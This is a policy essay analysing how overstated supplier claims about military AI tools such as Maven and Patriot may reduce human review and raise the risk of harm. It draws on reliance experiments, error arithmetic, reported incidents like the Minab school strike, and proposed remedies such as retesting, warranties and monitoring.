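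Study participants were more willing to approve a simulated strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and that the researchers found no automation bias. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

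The experiments tested explanations, not assurance labels. A higher approval rate is not necessarily an improvement, because a persuasive explanation could lead someone to approve a strike they should have refused. People may also be more careful in a study than in a war. A passage from the paper, quoted by a reader of Schneier's blog, cites reports that many operators in Gaza approved suggestions from Lavender, a fielded Israeli system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

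### Procurement officials

None of these experiments tested procurement officials reading suppliers' claims, a task very unlike identifying an airplane in ten seconds. An evaluation team may have months, several rival bids and a technical adviser, which should weaken the effect of any one word. But the team may also repeat a supplier's word in its briefings, and later readers may mistake it for the team's own finding.

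GAO interviewed program officials who believed that untested weapons were secure. The interviews show that officials can be overconfident, but not that labels make them so. Researchers could test the effect of a label fairly cheaply by giving officials two versions of the same bid, with identical test results, and calling the product "proven" in only one. If officials scored that version higher, the difference would be due to the word.

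### Patriot in 2003

In real operations, people's reliance on a system depends on much more than its description. The Patriot air-defense system is an example. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Two days later, another battery locked on to an American F-16. The following week, a Patriot hit a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. Friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of the system's engagements in that war.

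The software had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the electronic system for recognizing friendly aircraft had also failed. The crew could have held fire, but doctrine made that less likely. The Army expected heavy missile attacks in Iraq, which would leave little time for human decisions, so the batteries ran with a good deal of autonomy. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the Defense Science Board's finding that this required crews to trust the automation. Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice favored the automated settings. An operator who doubted the computer would have had to go against both the doctrine and the default setting before a possible missile arrived.

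Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, questioned why the batteries were shooting at aircraft at all. The coalition controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft there was American or British. Nearly every report of an enemy aircraft would have been a false alarm, as with the detector searching for rare launchers. Coyle called for "much more restrictive rules of engagement" if Patriot could not tell a missile from an airplane.

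Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe a console that marked friendly objects in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red, and they describe its operator as "detached from automation". A red symbol alone does not show how confident the software is or what evidence it used, so an operator would have to look elsewhere for a reason to doubt the label.

According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, an Army research team that studied the incidents mainly recommended that the Army give operators effective control instead of "undisciplined automation" and reconsider how much expertise a Patriot crew needs. The Defense Science Board supported both ideas.

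SpaceNews reported that the board also called Patriot's missile defense in the war a "substantial success". That can be accurate and still be a poor guide to whether the system can recognize a friendly jet. These accounts contain no evidence that praise for Patriot led the crews to trust it, and the crews may have been following procedures they had no part in writing. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an organization's procedures tell staff to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedures, not with a bias in the operator. An assurance claim might therefore mainly affect the people who write procedures, whom the label experiments did not study.

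### When people ignore a good tool

Distrust of an automated system can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

Over-reliance and under-reliance on an AI aid can cause equally many errors. Suppose an analyst judges whether 100 vehicles are military and gets 75 right. If an aid would get 90 right, an analyst who ignores it makes 15 more errors than one who always follows it. If the supplier claims 90 but the aid gets only 60 right in the field, an analyst who always follows it makes 15 more errors than they would alone. Without knowing the aid's true accuracy, the analyst can't tell whether it is better to follow or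 ignore it.

Reducing overreliance on AI does not automatically reduce underreliance. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice much less often than the public did, but rejected correct advice just as often. Some of those rejections may reflect the cadets' confidence in their own answers rather than distrust of AI. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system more after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. Lushenko warns that military users may be so skeptical that they keep intervening and lose the benefit of the tool.

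High accuracy can also make users more likely to miss a system's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Users of a consistently good system get little practice catching its mistakes. Even a truthful label such as "90 percent accurate" does not help them identify which answers are wrong. For that they need information about the specific case, such as whether the image was taken at dusk or from an angle the testers never tried.

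## When overstated assurance raises the risk of harm

Experiments on reliance show that some people defer more to advice described as tested, but not that anyone gets hurt as a result. For an overstated assurance claim to increase real risk, four things have to be true:

1. The claim goes further than the evidence behind it.
2. People who make decisions about the system believe the claim.
3. Because they believe it, they check the system's output less or use the system more widely.
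4. That change increases the expected harm.

If any of these is false in a particular case, the claim may still be dishonest or waste public money, but it has not made the system more dangerous in this way.

### Claims that exceed their evidence

RSRE's director advertised a "proven correct design" for the VIPER chip when the chain of proof had gaps, and MORSE reported a security score of 104 when a consultant's figure was -142. Publicized cases like these cannot show how often suppliers overstate their claims, but the argument is about what happens when they do, so it doesn't require overstatement to be common.

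Vague claims are harder to assess because anyone who acts on a phrase like "mission-ready" has to decide what it means. One officer may take it to cover use in daylight over open ground, and another may assume it includes snow. The evidence has to support whichever meaning the officer acts on, and a supplier who chose a vague phrase has left that meaning to chance.

### Whether decision-makers believe the claims

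After a contracting team buys a tool, other people usually come to rely on the claims made for it. A watch officer who joins a unit two years after the purchase never saw the rival bids or heard the technical adviser's doubts, and may know the tool only by its reputation. Military buyers themselves may discount sales talk, and GAO's review of AI purchases did not establish whether any slogan had changed a decision.

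An official who privately doubts that a system is safe may still approve it because the supplier's certificate would justify the decision to an inquiry. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, so its approval can't have depended on finding the case convincing. Overstated assurance can therefore raise the risk of harm when people act as if it were true, even if they don't believe it. This makes the argument apply more widely but also harder to test, because a survey of officials' beliefs would miss those who sign despite their doubts.

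### Less checking and wider use

Direct evidence on this step is thin. Calling an AI adviser "extensively tested" had only a small effect on the general public, though a larger one on West Point cadets. Other pressures probably matter more. The department's January 2026 strategy prioritizes speed, and officers who must approve 1,000 targets in a day will check each one briefly, however the supplier describes the software. Habit may also reduce checking. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research in which people who used language models spent less and less time scrutinizing the results. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

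A label could still matter a great deal if it influences the few people who decide how many reviewers a unit gets or where it may use a tool. Each of those decisions affects thousands of recommendations, and officials make them by reading documents that contain assurance claims. Officials are now making some large decisions of this kind. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the department went from one to eight AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks without a matching increase in staff or facilities for evaluation. The Trump administration has also given officials 90 days to rewrite the policy on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the department would prevent unintended harm to American and allied personnel.

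If suppliers' descriptions of reliability shaped a policy like that, the effect could be far larger than any effect in the airplane experiments. This mechanism is plausible, but no study has measured it.

### When less checking increases harm

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Analysts review every recommendation and catch 80 percent of the errors, so 10 get through. The tool then acquires a label such as "proven", and the unit reviews only a random half of the recommendations.

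| Situation | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label, full review | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Label only, half reviewed | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Label and a better tool, half reviewed | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Better tool, full review | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The label alone triples the number of errors that get through, although the software is the same. But if the work that earned the label also cut the error rate to 1 percent, only six errors get through, and the unit is better off than before despite checking less. The last row shows that the reduced review still lets through four more errors than checking everything would, but analysts have 500 fewer recommendations to review.

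If a tool makes N recommendations with error rate e, and reviewers check a share s of them and catch a share c of the errors they see, then N × e × (1 − sc) errors get through. With 1,000 recommendations, half of them reviewed, and 80 percent of the errors in those caught, that is 1,000 × e × 0.6. This equals the original 10 errors when e is about 1.7 percent. The tool's error rate therefore has to fall to about a third of its original level to offset the errors that get through because the label reduced review.

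The break-even error rate depends on how many errors the reviewers were catching. If they caught 95 percent, the tool's error rate would have to fall from 5 percent to roughly 0.5 percent to make up for halving the review. If they caught only 20 percent, a fall to 4.4 percent would be enough. An unearned label therefore adds the most risk in units where review was working well, and very little where it was already a formality.

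Analysts would have good reason to review only half of the recommendations if they knew where the tool tends to fail. Instead of picking recommendations at random, they might concentrate on the difficult ones and spend the time they saved examining those more closely. If 90 percent of the errors were in the half they reviewed, and the extra time let them catch 90 percent of those, fewer than 10 errors would get through, even with the original tool. But calling the tool "proven" doesn't give analysts the information they need to choose that half.

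Wider use can increase the total number of errors even when each recommendation is more reliable. If the better tool impresses commanders so much that they use it for 5,000 recommendations, with half reviewed, 30 errors get through, three times as many as before. That volume is plausible, since Kane and Chaudhry cite a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day for Maven. Whether harm has increased depends on whether the unit would have struck the extra 4,000 targets without the tool. If it would have, using a method that let through 10 errors per 1,000, the tool has prevented 20 errors. If not, the tool has added 20.

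Supporters of military AI often compare it with human performance. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold for acceptable risk, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. The comparison still seems necessary for anyone choosing between a tool and the method it replaces, but counting errors is not enough, because ten analysts working separately tend to make scattered mistakes, while one fault in a shared tool can produce the same mistake in every unit at once.

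### Arguments for ambitious claims and for speed

An ambitious claim can push a supplier to do the work that makes it true. Publicly promising an error rate of 1 percent gives engineers a target and managers a reason to pay for testing. VIPER's history is at least consistent with this, since the evidence for the chip improved after RSRE advertised its proof.

People may start to rely on a claim as soon as they hear it, before the improvement arrives. In the example, suppose the unit acts on the label immediately and the better tool arrives after five batches of 1,000 recommendations. The unit lets through 20 extra errors per batch, or 100 in all. The better tool then lets through four fewer errors per batch than the original arrangement, so it takes another 25 batches to make up for the wait. A supplier can avoid this by announcing the 1 percent figure as a target, which still commits the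 engineers but gives the unit no reason to cut its reviews yet.

Delaying a better tool also harms people. If a unit's old method lets through 20 errors per 1,000 and the new tool with full review lets through 10, the unit lets through 10 extra errors in every batch of 1,000 it handles the old way while waiting for a test report. Enthusiasts can add that soldiers often distrust new tools, so a confident label may persuade them to switch. On these numbers, the label helps if it gets soldiers to use the tool without making them check it less carefully. If it also leads them to halve their review, 30 errors per 1,000 get through, which is worse than the old method.

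Competition with China also adds pressure to move quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 1,300 AI workers have called for slower development. Opponents, including some in the administration, reply, "What about China?" and fear losing a lead they believe is about six months. An unnamed official told the newspaper that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Testers could run well-prepared automated tests in that time, but they could hardly observe a unit using the model in a realistic exercise.

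Khlaaf and Myers West answer that Chauncey Starr and other engineers worked out how to set limits on nuclear risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. They also think hasty adoption may help China, because adversaries could exploit weaknesses in poorly tested systems. The historical comparison shows that a country can set safety thresholds during a rivalry, though doing so may still have drawbacks. The comparison is also limited because a language model may be out of date within months, whereas a reactor design stays the same for decades.

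Kane and Chaudhry are more sympathetic to speed, and think the Pentagon was right to remove many of its barriers to AI. But they argue that compressing evaluation can be self-defeating, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and work around it. They also point out that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so removing barriers evidently did not produce them on schedule.

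These are good arguments for fielding a useful tool early, but they don't justify overstating the evidence for it. The department can issue a tool quickly and still tell troops what nobody has tested.

### The school in Minab

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, on February 28, 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the fielded Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

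On the first day, two cruise missiles hit the Shajaret Tayebe Primary School in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States, counted 157 dead (including 123 children), and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). As of September, the US military had not officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

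The accounts of what went wrong come from unnamed people and leaked findings. EconoTimes summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that relied on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that Maven then listed it among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts. It did not report that software ordered the attack, and these details do not establish what part, if any, Claude played in recommending the school.

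A Los Angeles Times report, summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, instead describes the central failures as an intelligence analyst's missed note that the site was a school and computer systems that did not exchange data. The two accounts are compatible, because a tool that never received the note would have kept using the old record.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person could still have relied too heavily on a list. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported in July that members of Congress wanted the Pentagon's findings made public. By October 23 the Pentagon had neither published them nor announced a date.

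The reported overconfidence in Maven is the closest match in the public record to this section's argument. If the sources are right, people trusted the tool too much and checked its output too little. But no account traces that confidence to a supplier's brochure, a test certificate or an official's description of Maven as proven. It could have come from successful exercises, the pace of the first day or habit. The other known explanations for the mistake are also strong. An out-of-date record can mislead a very accurate system, and more specialists might have caught the mistake however much their colleagues trusted Maven. Lawmakers including Crow and Warren wrote to Hegseth about deficiencies in the department's efforts to protect civilians, citing an evaluation by its inspector general.

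To look for the link directly, investigators would need the training materials and briefings staff received on Maven's reliability, and any order that cut the number of reviewers or the time for each review. If such an order cited an accuracy claim, and the tests behind that claim did not cover old target records, all four steps would be present.

### The Chinese ship and the senators' request

The other widely reported incident hurt nobody. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The report was false, and someone had used AI to help produce it. The military nearly intercepted and boarded the ship, according to the summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered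 U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

This story also relies on unnamed sources, and the published summaries do not identify the AI tool involved. The story includes no supplier's claim. But readers of a finished intelligence report normally assume that an analyst has checked it, so the format itself implies assurance. That assurance would have come from the organization that issued the report, not the company that sold the software. The incident is also not a simple case of unchecked reliance, because somebody did check, though barely in time.

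In September three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate both incidents. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. Their letter relies on public reports and refers to a "potential" AI hallucination in the ship case. The senators suspect that the agencies put rapid adoption ahead of effective governance, which could cause errors even if every supplier described its product accurately.

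They also asked whether AI-enabled targeting had failed significantly in other cases that the public does not know about. This is the more useful request, because outsiders have little evidence beyond the two incidents that reached the press, and two incidents cannot show how often such errors occur. A notice from the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) lists an evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency integrated Maven, dated 18 days before the Minab strike, but the evaluation is classified.

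### Early use of Maven in Somalia and Syria

Supporters have also claimed that Maven reduces civilian harm by making targeting more accurate. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence for either part of that claim. The analysis covers Somalia, where US forces began using an early version of Maven in December 2017. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes with and without it. Commanders may also have changed the pace of strikes or the rules for approving them in the same period. The analysis therefore weakens the claim of benefit more than it shows that Maven caused harm.

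A case from Syria shows why "more accurate" can be ambiguous. *Maven's dawn* (2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said the people inside were farm workers on their way home. Two of them died. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If the survivor is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, as it was built to do, and the mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat. A claim that the software could detect vehicles would have been true but would not have supported the decision to fire.

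### Remedies

Each of the usual remedies acts on a different part of the argument.

| Remedy | What it can prevent | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tied to a version and conditions | A claim that exceeds its evidence | Later readers repeat the claim without the conditions |
| Published test limits | Decision-makers believing more than the tests support | Secrecy, or a document that no operator reads |
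| Independent retesting after updates | An accurate claim becoming false | Too few testers, or too little time |
| Warranties | Suppliers profiting from a false claim | Nobody counts the errors |
| Monitoring in use | Reduced checking that continues after the tool proves unreliable | The first error is irreversible |

The easiest remedy is to state the version and test conditions that a claim covers. A supplier that has already run the tests can add "release 2.1, daylight, open ground" with almost no extra work. This does not stop anyone from shortening the claim later, as happened when an award notice for MORSE became a headline, but publishing the limits of the tests makes shortened claims easier to catch. Where secrecy rules out publication, sharing the limits with only operators and overseers would still let units plan around a weakness. Even basic contract terms are often missing now.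 In July, Warren (2026) complained that the department had released virtually no contract details about its May agreements with AI companies.

Retesting is the most demanding remedy. To show with 95 percent confidence that the tool in the example is below the break-even error rate of 1.7 percent, testers would need about 180 independent recommendations without an error. A tool that errs 1 percent of the time would have about a one in six chance of passing, so a fair test would have to be larger and allow a few errors. Testers would have to repeat it for every significant update, even though the Pentagon's test office has been cut. The January strategy also requires units to adopt new models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry report that a presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to provide it and directed no money to it. Keeping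 a large, secret set of test cases ready before each model comes out would save some testing time.

A warranty can make false claims expensive for a supplier. Suppose the supplier promises to pay $10,000 for each error above 1 percent in an audited batch of 1,000. A supplier whose tool meets the claim would owe little or nothing. One whose tool errs 5 percent of the time would owe about $400,000 per batch, and so would probably not make the promise. A supplier's willingness to offer the warranty is therefore better evidence than the word "proven". But the payment goes to the government, not to the people harmed, and the warranty deters false claims only if someone audits the results.

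Monitoring is the remedy most likely to work when the others have failed, because it doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty. In the example, analysts who review 500 recommendations from the unimproved tool catch about 20 errors. If the error rate were 1 percent, they would catch about four. One batch is therefore enough to show that the label is wrong, as long as somebody has written down the expected number and compares it with the count. That person also needs the authority to restore full review.

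The Yeshiva World reports that after Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A second tool can help if it draws on different information, such as recent imagery, but it will confirm the error if it uses the same out-of-date record.

Monitoring wartime results also comes too late for the first victims. The missiles hit the school on the first day of the war, before anyone could have compared a batch of results with a promised error rate. Commanders would have to make that comparison in exercises, using the real target records, and check both how many entries are out of date and how accurately the software reads them.
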